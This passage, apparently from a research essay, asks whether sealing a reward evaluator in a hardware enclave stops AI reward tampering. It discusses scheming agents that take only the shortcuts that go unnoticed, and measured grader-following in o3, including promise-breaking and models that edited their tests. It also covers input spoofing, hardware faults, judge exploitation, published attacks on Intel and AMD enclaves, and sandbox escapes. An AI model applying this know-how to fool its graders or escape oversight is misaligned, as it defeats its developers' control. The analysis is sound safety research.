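In a discussion of the essay, Cotra extended the argument to cases where overseers revise a reward after discovering, perhaps much later, that the agent misled them. Training then favours agents whose actions lead to a high final reward after all revisions. An agent that could take over the data centre and edit the record might accept low scores in the meantime. A commenter objected that this assumes the agent wants reward for its own sake, and that an agent that had learned to value not hurting people would not care about the edited numbers. Cotra answered that the agent might want something that follows from a high reward, such as more copies of itself, or have a long-term goal that requires it to survive.

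The commenter accepted that late revisions would teach agents to care about the longer run, but not that they would end up with anything worse than a long-run wish to please people. The exchange did not settle that question, but it showed a drawback of revisable scores, which is that an agent could gain by editing them later. Developers could remove that gain by sealing each score permanently, but then they could no longer correct their own mistakes.

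### Showing the button or hiding it

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, devised the reward-button bargain described earlier. When a commenter asked how to reconcile it with Turner's essay, Byrnes said both arguments were correct. Turner denies that every agent must end up wanting the button pressed, while Byrnes claims that developers can deliberately produce one that does.

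The two also had different learners in mind. Turner was thinking mostly of model-free methods, and Byrnes of agents that plan with a model of the world and have a critic that learns to predict reward. If such an agent sees someone press the button just before each reward, Byrnes expects its critic to learn the pattern after a few presses. The agent would then want the press itself, much as a hungry person wants food and not the brain signal that eating produces.

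Another commenter doubted that this wish would last, since people addicted to drugs often want to be free of the craving. Byrnes replied that addicts have competing desires, which the designers of an agent could leave out. An agent might at first want other red buttons pressed too, but if it kept learning, it would find that only the real one brought a reward.

The opposite design hides the button from the agent. After the agent sends an email, its developers sometimes pause it, read the email and choose a score. They then restart the agent with the reward applied directly to its learning process. The agent sees no button or disapproving face, so the critic can associate the reward only with the email. The first commenter compared this to the brain's reward circuitry, which is hard to reach, unlike money, which people can steal. The commenter asked why an agent trained this way wouldn't simply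 learn to value good work. An enclave would be a natural place for the hidden button.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that a trained agent may learn to value work that seems good. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for lying and getting caught. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to take a shortcut, and its overseers would notice 90 of them. A shortcut gains 1 point if nobody notices and loses 5 if somebody does. Complete honesty earns nothing extra, and taking every shortcut loses 440 points, but taking only the 10 that go unnoticed gains 10. Better oversight shrinks that gain but doesn't remove it unless the overseers catch everything. The agent also has to be able to tell which shortcuts would be noticed, which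 becomes easier as it grows more capable.

Byrnes does not think planted temptations would solve this, because an agent punished for taking one might only get better at recognising them. He compares it to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times and would still leave if the guards were gone and the gate was open. The comparison is persuasive for an agent that already wants to escape, but it does less to show whether training would make an agent want to, which is the point Turner disputes.

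One participant in the discussion thought an agent that wants reward might even be preferable for a time, provided it cares only about the current episode, because it would be less likely to scheme for long-run objectives. Its overseers would also know what it wanted and could build the barrier accordingly.

Byrnes limits how far his argument applies to present language models, because most of their ability comes from text and training on human ratings adjusts them only lightly. He is more concerned about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, for instance by running tests on code. He says models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and he expects more such training to weaken the good behaviour learned from text. If he is right, a model should focus more on its grader as this training continues.

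### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval and a model that pursues what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers can change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a language model documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five. This shows that a model can turn a belief about its grader into a general policy, but not that models do so by default, because the researchers had trained this one to exploit the errors.

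Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the tendency in models that nobody had deliberately trained to have it. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of each model and trained them further on invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain choice and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If G is the grader, D the rival authority and *f* the choice, the measure is

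gap = rate of *f* when G prefers *f* and D opposes it − rate of *f* when D prefers *f* and G opposes it.

A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader. The rival is necessary because a model told only that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. It took about 4,600 documents to teach each set of beliefs, and each copy learned two sets. In 2025, Anthropic had used similar documents to tell models either that Claude, its own model, frequently exploits its reward or that it never does. Højmark and colleagues left the behaviour of AI models out of their documents, since a model might imitate the behaviour described.

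They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Most tests concerned harmless programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the rival was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. How much the models favored one of those rivals over another changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other sets, including the longer programming exercises.

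In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then complete a task that required the tool. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A similar test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

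The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit their test files. The table gives the gap in favour of the grader, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Choice measured | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in training | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before and after learning to cheat | Programming style | 33 | 86 |
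| Kimi K2.5, before and after learning to cheat | Programming style | 2 | 15 |

These results favour Cotra and Byrnes on an important point, since reinforcement learning made behaviour depend more on what the model thought its grader wanted. But they do not show that the models preferred reward to finishing the task, because breaking the promise completed the task and code works equally well with either kind of quotation mark. Højmark and colleagues give an example closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late o3 version for an odd number, a stray note described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. However, they acknowledge that they hand-picked their examples, and the model did not interfere with any grader. An enclave would not have changed any of these choices, because the models acted on beliefs about the grader and did not need access to it.

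The method has weaknesses. Making the invented beliefs affect behaviour reliably took many attempts, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model ignored the documents. The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It generally identified the right one, but on three of the four sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned the same way. The finding about o3 also comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short.

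Evidence from inside other models also supports this case, but it is weaker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' own summary of their work, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in the later Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Most of the changes were in superficial habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious rise in misbehaviour. These models seem to have learned what their graders reward, which is different from trying to take control of the graders.

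## Whether protecting the program protects the score

A perfect enclave would prevent any agent from reading or changing the evaluator inside it. But the evaluator would still need an account of the agent's work, and its score could be no more accurate than that account.

If the diamond counter from the grid runs in such an enclave and is connected to the camera, the agent can still raise its score by taping pictures of four diamonds to the lens. The counter finds four diamonds in the image and returns 4, even though the goal area is empty, and the enclave signs the score. The signature is valid because the approved program did compute 4 from that image.

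In terms of the decision rule, the enclave reduces the agent's chance of rewriting the counter to nearly zero but does not change its chance of fooling the camera. Putting tape on the lens is also much easier than exploiting a processor, so a score-seeking agent might have done that even if the program had been unprotected.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave this problem a general form. Its "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs before receiving them. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a short program that transforms whatever the world sends back. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, and an agent that wants accurate information can leave it that way.

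They compared four idealised planners with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Fixes the reward at 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
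| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as possible | Does not use it consistently, because signals it wrote itself teach it too little |

For the reinforcement learner, let *P* be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and *r* the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth more than *P*, since the reward is 1 whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even assuming generously that a world without a box would give the full reward. The agent therefore switches to the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is 77% if *r* is 0.7 and 56% if *r* is 0.2.

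The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence. The value of its goal halves with every step of delay, so if honest work takes 10 steps and a faked success takes 3, it will use the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

The reinforcement learner can still plan after falsifying its reward because it can leave its other observations alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they lose information about the real environment. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of that setting, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. An agent that can feed a sealed evaluator false inputs could therefore have the same reason to protect itself as one that has taken control of the evaluator.

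Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. Their argument covers an ideal version that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect a learning version to behave similarly. Such an agent would be of little use to someone who wants diamonds collected, because it would collect them only if doing so taught it something. Ring and Orseau also note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an early source of the current-function idea, would not keep an agent from using the box.

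### Rating the agent's history or its beliefs

In Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams, input tampering follows a path from the agent's action to the sensor's state, then to the observation and the reward. Sealing the scoring function leaves that path intact. The two remedies they analyse both give the evaluator better information than the latest image.

The first is to score the whole history of actions and observations. In the camera version of the grid, the evaluator could give reward only if the agent moves up one tile, moves right one tile and stops, which is the honest way to do the task. A detour to the tile that adds fake diamonds would appear in the history and get no reward. A scoring function like this exists for any task that some fixed rule of behaviour reliably performs. But a designer who knew the right moves in advance could program them directly. A useful evaluator has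 to accept many honest routes, including ones nobody thought of, and still reject the dishonest ones. It also needs a log of actions that the agent can't edit, which a sandbox could supply.

The other remedy is Bill Hibbard's proposal to rate the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped up four pictures presumably knows that the goal area is empty, so a function that reads its beliefs would return 0. Hibbard (2013) applies the same reasoning to himself in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He avoids methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now. He grants that the method requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has more basic problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may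 shoot himself while drying his hair.

The evaluator also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent stores 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9). The same evaluator would then reward the opposite outcome. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent that plans for such changes may try to preserve its predictive model. They say an agent that ignores the changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model, as long as the evaluator stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Either agent might still find belief states that the evaluator misreads. The beliefs will also track the diamonds only if some observations reveal where the diamonds are.

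This remedy works poorly with an enclave. The agent's belief would be another input from outside the enclave, and an agent that writes its own report can misstate its belief. To prevent that, designers would have to run the agent's predictive model inside the enclave too, which would make the protected program too long for engineers to check line by line.

### A planner that finds a fault in its own machine

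In the cases so far, the agent has had to interfere with something outside the enclave. A planner may get a false score without interfering with anything, because its evaluator scores descriptions of possible worlds that the planner's own search produces.

Even if the designers specify the right function and the programmers implement it without a bug, the program still runs on physical memory. Many memory chips have a weakness known as row-hammer, in which very rapid access to one row of cells can flip bits in the next row. Let W be a description of a world that happens to trigger this fault when the evaluator processes it. Ordinary worlds score between 0 and 1, but the flipped bits give W a score of 999,999,999. The planner keeps the best plan it has found so far, so once it reaches the plan that leads to W, no ordinary plan can replace it. The planner then starts making the real world match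 W, whatever W describes, without having rewritten any code or forged an image.

A defender of the planner can reply that the planner has good reason to prevent this. Let X be a future in which the faulty evaluator remains in use and misjudges W, and Y a future in which the agent repairs the evaluator before it misjudges W. The evaluator errs on W but not on X or Y, so it compares those two futures as a sound evaluator would and should favour Y. The agent also seems to have plenty of time for the repair, because a natural fault is more likely to crash the program or spoil something unimportant than to produce an enormous score.

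That is right only if the planner considers X and Y before it finds W. If it finds W first, W outranks every other plan, including the plan to repair the evaluator. A low rating for "my search runs into a hardware fault" doesn't prevent this, because ordinary search procedures never compute that rating or use it to guide the search. Greater capability speeds up both the repair and the search, so it doesn't determine which comes first. People would think of hardware faults in general long before they found an input that triggers one. A system that is much better at narrow technical search than at reflecting on its own design might find the input first, perhaps before it has taken any action.

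How likely the planner is to find W depends on how it searches. A planner that only submits descriptions and receives numbers is unlikely to find W if similar descriptions score normally, because nothing leads it towards W. The fault may also depend on what the machine was doing a moment earlier, so the same description might score normally the next time. The danger is greater if the planner can study its own hardware and the technical literature on memory chips, and if its designers have, in effect, told it to maximise the machine's output by any route instead of the function they specified.

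Natural faults can produce wrong results without causing a crash, which weakens the assumption that they mostly cause crashes. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes hundreds of processors at Facebook that returned wrong results without any error message. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that defective chips pass manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. *SiliFuzz* (2021) points out that silent errors can be worse than crashes, because most server software can recover from a crash but not from an unnoticed wrong number. However, none of these faults involved a planner looking for high scores, and a random error will seldom produce a high score.

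Several standard precautions would make W harder to find. Running the evaluator on several machines and comparing the results catches faults specific to one chip, and SiliFuzz finds defective processors in a similar way. Identical machines might share a fault that depends on how the program is laid out in memory, so engineers can also build several versions with randomly varied layouts. Formal verification can rule out bugs in the code, but the proof usually assumes that the hardware executes the code correctly. A range check would reject 999,999,999 but not a faulty score of 1, which would still beat a legitimate score of 0.97.

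Varied builds could help a great deal. If one build overrates one input in a billion and the planner examines a trillion inputs, it will encounter about a thousand overrated ones. If the planner instead uses the median score from three builds that err independently, an input is overrated only when at least two builds overrate it, and the expected number of overrated inputs among the trillion falls to about 0.000003. This calculation doesn't hold if the builds share a flaw.

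### Learned evaluators under heavy search

A trained reward model can make the same kind of error on sound hardware. Its mistakes are part of the function it learned, so three copies on three machines will give the same wrong score. These mistakes also tend to be easier to find than W, because many of them are gradual. If a model slightly overrates long answers, each extra sentence raises the score a little, so training can lead to longer and longer answers.

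An error does no harm if it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that adds the same constant to every true score, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. Errors do harm when they favour outputs that the search can reach. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores higher than any legitimate answer. If a system generates 10 answers and keeps the top scorer, the chance of keeping a worthless one is about 0.1%. That chance rises to 9.5% with 1,000 answers and to over 99% with 50,000, even though the evaluator's accuracy stays the same.

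In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, to answer medical questions. An inexpensive language model judged each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested Qwen3-8B on a separate set of medical questions. The training judge marked its answers, and so did a stronger judge from another company that cost 20 times as much.

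Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had widened from 29 points to 44. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge makes mistakes too, so the size of the gap doesn't measure the error exactly. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the model changed, but the answers make this less likely. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

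No agent touched the judge in these experiments. An enclave would have signed every inflated score.

As a remedy, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion was always there to exploit. With about half the criteria missing, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. The scores still declined, but by less. On the science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

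Other evaluators fail in similar ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed after the model learned to exploit its judge, which rewarded short stock phrases with no reasoning behind them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a search to find nonsense that a top-ranked reward model scored at 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for good reference answers and −3.42 for random text. Conventional checking programs can also be exploited. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, exploited verifiers that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold for the whole function. A function can meet the condition at every sampled point and violate it in between.

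### When people supply the input

For many tasks, the last sensor is a person. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch gives the reward button to a man called Bob, whom a clever enough agent could threaten, deceive or replace. Heinisch would rather have the agent optimise a function of patterns in the world, but concedes that describing the patterns people value is the hard part. One commenter replied that the machine would still have to tell real success from apparent success using only sensory data.

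Bob has much the same problem. If he judges the agent's work from a report that the agent wrote, his approval depends on that report. A cryptographic signature could prove that the approval came from Bob, but not that he was well informed or free to refuse. Designers can make threats harder by hiding Bob's identity from the agent and blocking messages between them. But they can't block the work, which Bob has to look at and which may be the most persuasive thing the agent sends him.

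Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that would gain nothing by manipulating Bob. It optimises the scoring function that its user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Nothing it does to the real user changes what the user would have chosen under the harmless policy. For the same reason, the agent may ignore a real correction, such as a change the user makes to the function after learning something from the agent's actual behaviour. The agent also needs an accurate model of how users respond, and the calculations can require a lot of computation.

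### Signed sensors and independent measurements

Designers can extend the protection from the evaluator to the sensors that supply its data. A signed sensor, such as a camera, contains its own secret key and signs each measurement together with the time and a serial number. The enclave then rejects any image that did not come from the approved camera or that was taken too long ago. An agent that has taken over the computer between the camera and the enclave can no longer substitute an image of its choice. However, it can still put a picture of a diamond in front of the lens, and the camera will sign that image just as it would sign an image of a real diamond.

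Independent measurements test the claim about the world instead of the path the data took. In a real version of the diamond grid, designers could put a scale under the goal area and count the diamonds left in the storeroom. Pictures on the camera lens would not change either measurement. If the evaluator used the lowest of the three counts from the camera, scale and storeroom, the false score of 4 would become 0.

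| Remedy | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the evaluator on several machines | Faults in one machine | A false input that all of them receive |
| Signed camera | Forged, altered or old image files | Pictures or props in front of the lens |
| Camera, scale and storeroom count | Tricks that fool only one instrument | A single trick or accomplice that affects all three |
| Protected log of the agent's actions | Tampering that leaves a recognisable trace | Tampering that looks like ordinary work |
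| Later inspection by a person | Fakes that don't last or don't survive a close look | Deception of the inspector |

Independent measurements are probably more useful than signed sensors when the agent works near the sensors, and signed sensors are probably more useful when it works mainly on the network between the sensors and the evaluator. Extra instruments help more when they are independent. If an agent has a 10% chance of fooling each of three instruments, and fooling one doesn't help it fool the others, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three. But if all three send unsigned readings through the same computer, the agent only has to take control of that computer to alter them all. Signing the readings at the sensors prevents this, which makes independent measurements more useful.

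### Which tasks a sealed evaluator suits

How much protection a sealed evaluator gives depends on what lies between the agent's work and the evaluator's input. When an agent writes a formal mathematical proof, the evaluator can receive the proof itself, so there is no separate report of the work to falsify. The remaining risks are bugs in the checker and a badly stated theorem. In software repair, the input is nearly as direct if the evaluator runs the tests itself on the submitted code, but less direct if it reads a test log from a machine the agent controls. A robot that tidies a room has to be scored through sensors it can reach, and an adviser has to be scored largely by people it can influence. These two agents have little need to attack the sealed program, because they can change their scores by tampering with the sensors or influencing the people.

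Developers can test this for a particular task. They can seal the evaluator, give a team of people or a capable agent control of everything outside the enclave that the working agent will be able to reach, and count how many false results get high scores. This would show whether false inputs are an easier way to get a high score than breaking the enclave.

To find errors that appear only under heavy search, developers need a different test, which compares the score with a slower, more reliable check as training or search increases. The sample should come from the highest-scoring results, because the search selects those. If 200 such results include no false ones, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of results at that level are false. This figure applies only to that agent and that amount of search. In the medical experiment, the stronger judge's score peaked at step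 240 and then declined, so a check at that step would have missed the decline.

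## Whether the hardware would hold

Even when the evaluator's input can be trusted, as it can for a program that checks mathematical proofs, the score is only as reliable as the hardware that protects the evaluator. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least ten attacks on the enclaves Intel and AMD sell for servers. Some required a person to attach a device to the server's memory, while others required only control of the host, meaning the software that runs the server and the firmware that starts it. An agent might take over a host by itself, but it would need a person's help to attach a device.

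Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program. Its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. One server can run virtual machines for several customers, managed by a program called the hypervisor. TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to protect each virtual machine even from the hypervisor. The Attestable Audits prototype ran on a different product, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which these attacks did not target.

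### Attacks that need a person at the machine

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack made public in October 2025 that uses a device to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Hobbyists could build the device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

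The researchers took an Intel server that counted as fully up to date and extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on. They could use it to sign a statement that a program was running in an SGX or TDX enclave when it had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected GPUs while running the work unprotected, and extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

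Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

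DDRop, an attack that researchers from three universities and Google disclosed in September 2026, can alter protected data as well as read it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the device used costs under $200. The attacker must already control the server's software but needs only brief access to the machine. On Intel's TDX, the researchers read and changed the memory of a protected virtual machine, and made a machine under their own control pass as a trusted one. They showed some of these results only in TDX's default mode. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's chips was more limited and that a simple software patch isn't feasible. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and said that the attack fell outside their threat models.

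These weaknesses come from a design trade-off. SGX on personal computers could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some guarantees, including freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. AMD's design also lacks freshness. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers who discovered Battering RAM, an earlier physical attack, thought a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. A script that compares a program's output with the expected answers doesn't need a terabyte, so it could in principle run on hardware with less protected memory and stronger guarantees, but a large reward model needs too much memory for that.

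AMD sometimes fixes flaws it has not promised to protect against. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD classed the attack as outside the threat model but released fixes, the first in November 2025, nine months before it published the flaw.

### Attacks that need only the host

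In the same period, researchers broke SEV-SNP several times without physical access to the machine. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), an account from the German research centre CISPA, describes the first of these attacks in 2026, which let an attacker interfere with programs inside a protected virtual machine, skip password checks and eventually take over the whole machine. The attack works only when two threads share a processor core, a common setting that operators can turn off.

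AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on another. The scale gives a flaw a lower score if only an administrator can exploit it. That makes sense for most customers, but an agent that had taken over the host would have an administrator's powers. A flaw that lets the host take over the virtual machine is about as serious as possible for an isolated evaluator.

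*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) showed that an attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the firmware could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the first server fix to 26 November, about three months later.

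The same laboratory at ETH Zurich later published two related attacks. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) again attacked SEV-SNP from the hypervisor. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) read and changed memory inside a virtual machine that had fully passed attestation.

Mior and Skyfall became public in November 2026, three months after AMD's first fixes for them. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior let its discoverers read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts and, in a second test, forge an attestation report. They tested a single chip but think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although the server must contain a suitable device, such as a graphics card, as servers for AI work usually do.

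Skyfall only reads data. *SKYFALL* lists the saved state of protected virtual machines among the data the attack exposes, and the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. Read access is a risk even when the evaluator's code is public, because the enclave also holds the key that signs the scores. An agent that obtained this key could sign any score.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | AMD's response |
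|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | First fixes in mid-2025, six months before publication |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and firmware | Rated 5.9 out of 10; server fixes in November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, firmware and an attached device | First fix dated 12 August 2026; more planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | First fix dated 12 August 2026; more planned for November |

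AMD sends many of its fixes to server manufacturers, who pass them on to the owners, so a machine may stay vulnerable long after the date in the table.

Fabricked, Mior and an attack from October 2025 all corrupted the same table, in which the processor records who may use each page of memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes the October attack as a single write to that table. Mior's discoverers say it is a separate flaw from Fabricked and is unrelated to Fabricked's fix. The pattern recalls Zheng and colleagues' distinction between a patch and a boundary, because each repair blocked one route to the table and researchers then found another.

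SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attestation shows which software is running but not which machine is at the other end of the connection, so a client can verify a genuine enclave and still send its encrypted data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the software to the machine, and none prevented the diversion. A developer who sends hidden tests to an enclave could lose them this way.

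In November 2026, Google Cloud warned about three flaws in AMD's Turin chips that could leak data between programs inside one virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) says customers need to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. An agent that shares a virtual machine with its evaluator might be able to exploit such flaws without taking over the host.

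### An agent that cannot open the server

An agent that acts only through a computer can't carry out a physical attack unless someone helps it. It might pay a technician, or pose as a manager and send one a maintenance order. The helper wouldn't have to understand the device, and DDRop's discoverers are publishing the attack's design and code so that others can study it.

The agent might also benefit from a physical attack on a different machine. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they extracted to sign forged attestations on any processor. Because such a key is a file, someone who extracted one from a server at home could sell it, and an agent elsewhere could use it to present a fake enclave as real.

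Developers can defend against this by keeping a list of the individual processors they trust. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors in places known to be physically secure, and several operators are adopting similar checks. A developer who bought the evaluator's server knows which processor is in it and can reject attestations from all others. Locking the room and forbidding anyone to service the machine alone would make it harder for an agent to recruit a helper.

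Attacks through the host are a greater concern, because an agent could attempt them from where it already is. To reach the evaluator this way, the agent must gain control of the host and then break the enclave. If it has a 5% chance of taking the host and then a 2% chance of breaking a fully patched enclave, its chance of doing both is 0.1%. While a flaw like Mior remains unpatched and the agent knows how to use it, the chance of breaking the enclave is close to 100%. The overall chance then rises to nearly 5%, and the enclave adds almost no protection beyond what the host already gives.

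### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD designed these products for a customer who runs a program on someone else's server. In its threat model, AMD trusts the hardware, the chip's internal code, the security processor's firmware and the customer's own virtual machine, and treats the hypervisor and the rest of the firmware as potentially hostile. Fabricked and Mior therefore broke protections that AMD had promised, while TEE.fail and DDRop used attacks that AMD had not promised to stop.

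Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable if the customer can choose a reputable cloud company, which has guards and locked doors and could be sued if its staff opened customers' machines. The exclusion is a bigger problem when people use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator at all. Chuang and colleagues found this in several blockchain projects, including one that processes millions of dollars a month.

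An isolated evaluator has different enemies from a cloud customer's program.

| | Cloud customer's program | Isolated evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Main suspect | The host's owner or staff | An agent that rents space on the host or has taken it over |
| Physical access | The suspect may have it | The suspect needs a human accomplice |
| Source of the input | Mostly the customer | The suspect |
| Number of attempts | Limited by the risk of discovery | Possibly millions during training |
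| Deterrents | Contracts, courts and reputation | Whatever penalties the training program applies |

Some of these differences help the evaluator. The developer usually owns the server or has a contract with its owner, so the people with physical access are on the defending side. Most agents also start with less power than a hostile host, although an agent whose job includes administering servers may control the host from the start.

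The bottom half of the table is less favourable. AMD doesn't claim to protect a customer from bugs in the customer's own program, and such bugs matter more when an adversary supplies the input. Over a training run, even an attack that succeeds once in a million tries might affect the score. Attacks that crash the machine would at least attract attention if somebody investigates the crashes.

### How well models break isolation software

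*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) measured the skills an agent would need to take over a host. It tested models in March 2026 on escaping from containers, a light form of sandbox in which programs share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system). Each model had five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Large models had high success rates on the easier tasks, which would take a security professional less than half an hour. Those tasks included containers with excessive privileges or write access to the host's files, mistakes that careful operators can avoid.

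In May, Anthropic published harder tests in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The tests used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and confines it in its own sandbox. For each flaw, the models received a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and had 300 turns to write an attack. Across two variants of the test, with three trials of each, Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 program for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any of the flaws under the same conditions.

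A second benchmark used 898 known flaws in software that included V8 and the Linux kernel. Counting only attacks that used the intended flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks within two hours, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. The organisers had switched off some standard protections and given the models a description of each flaw, so the results mainly show how well the models can exploit known flaws.

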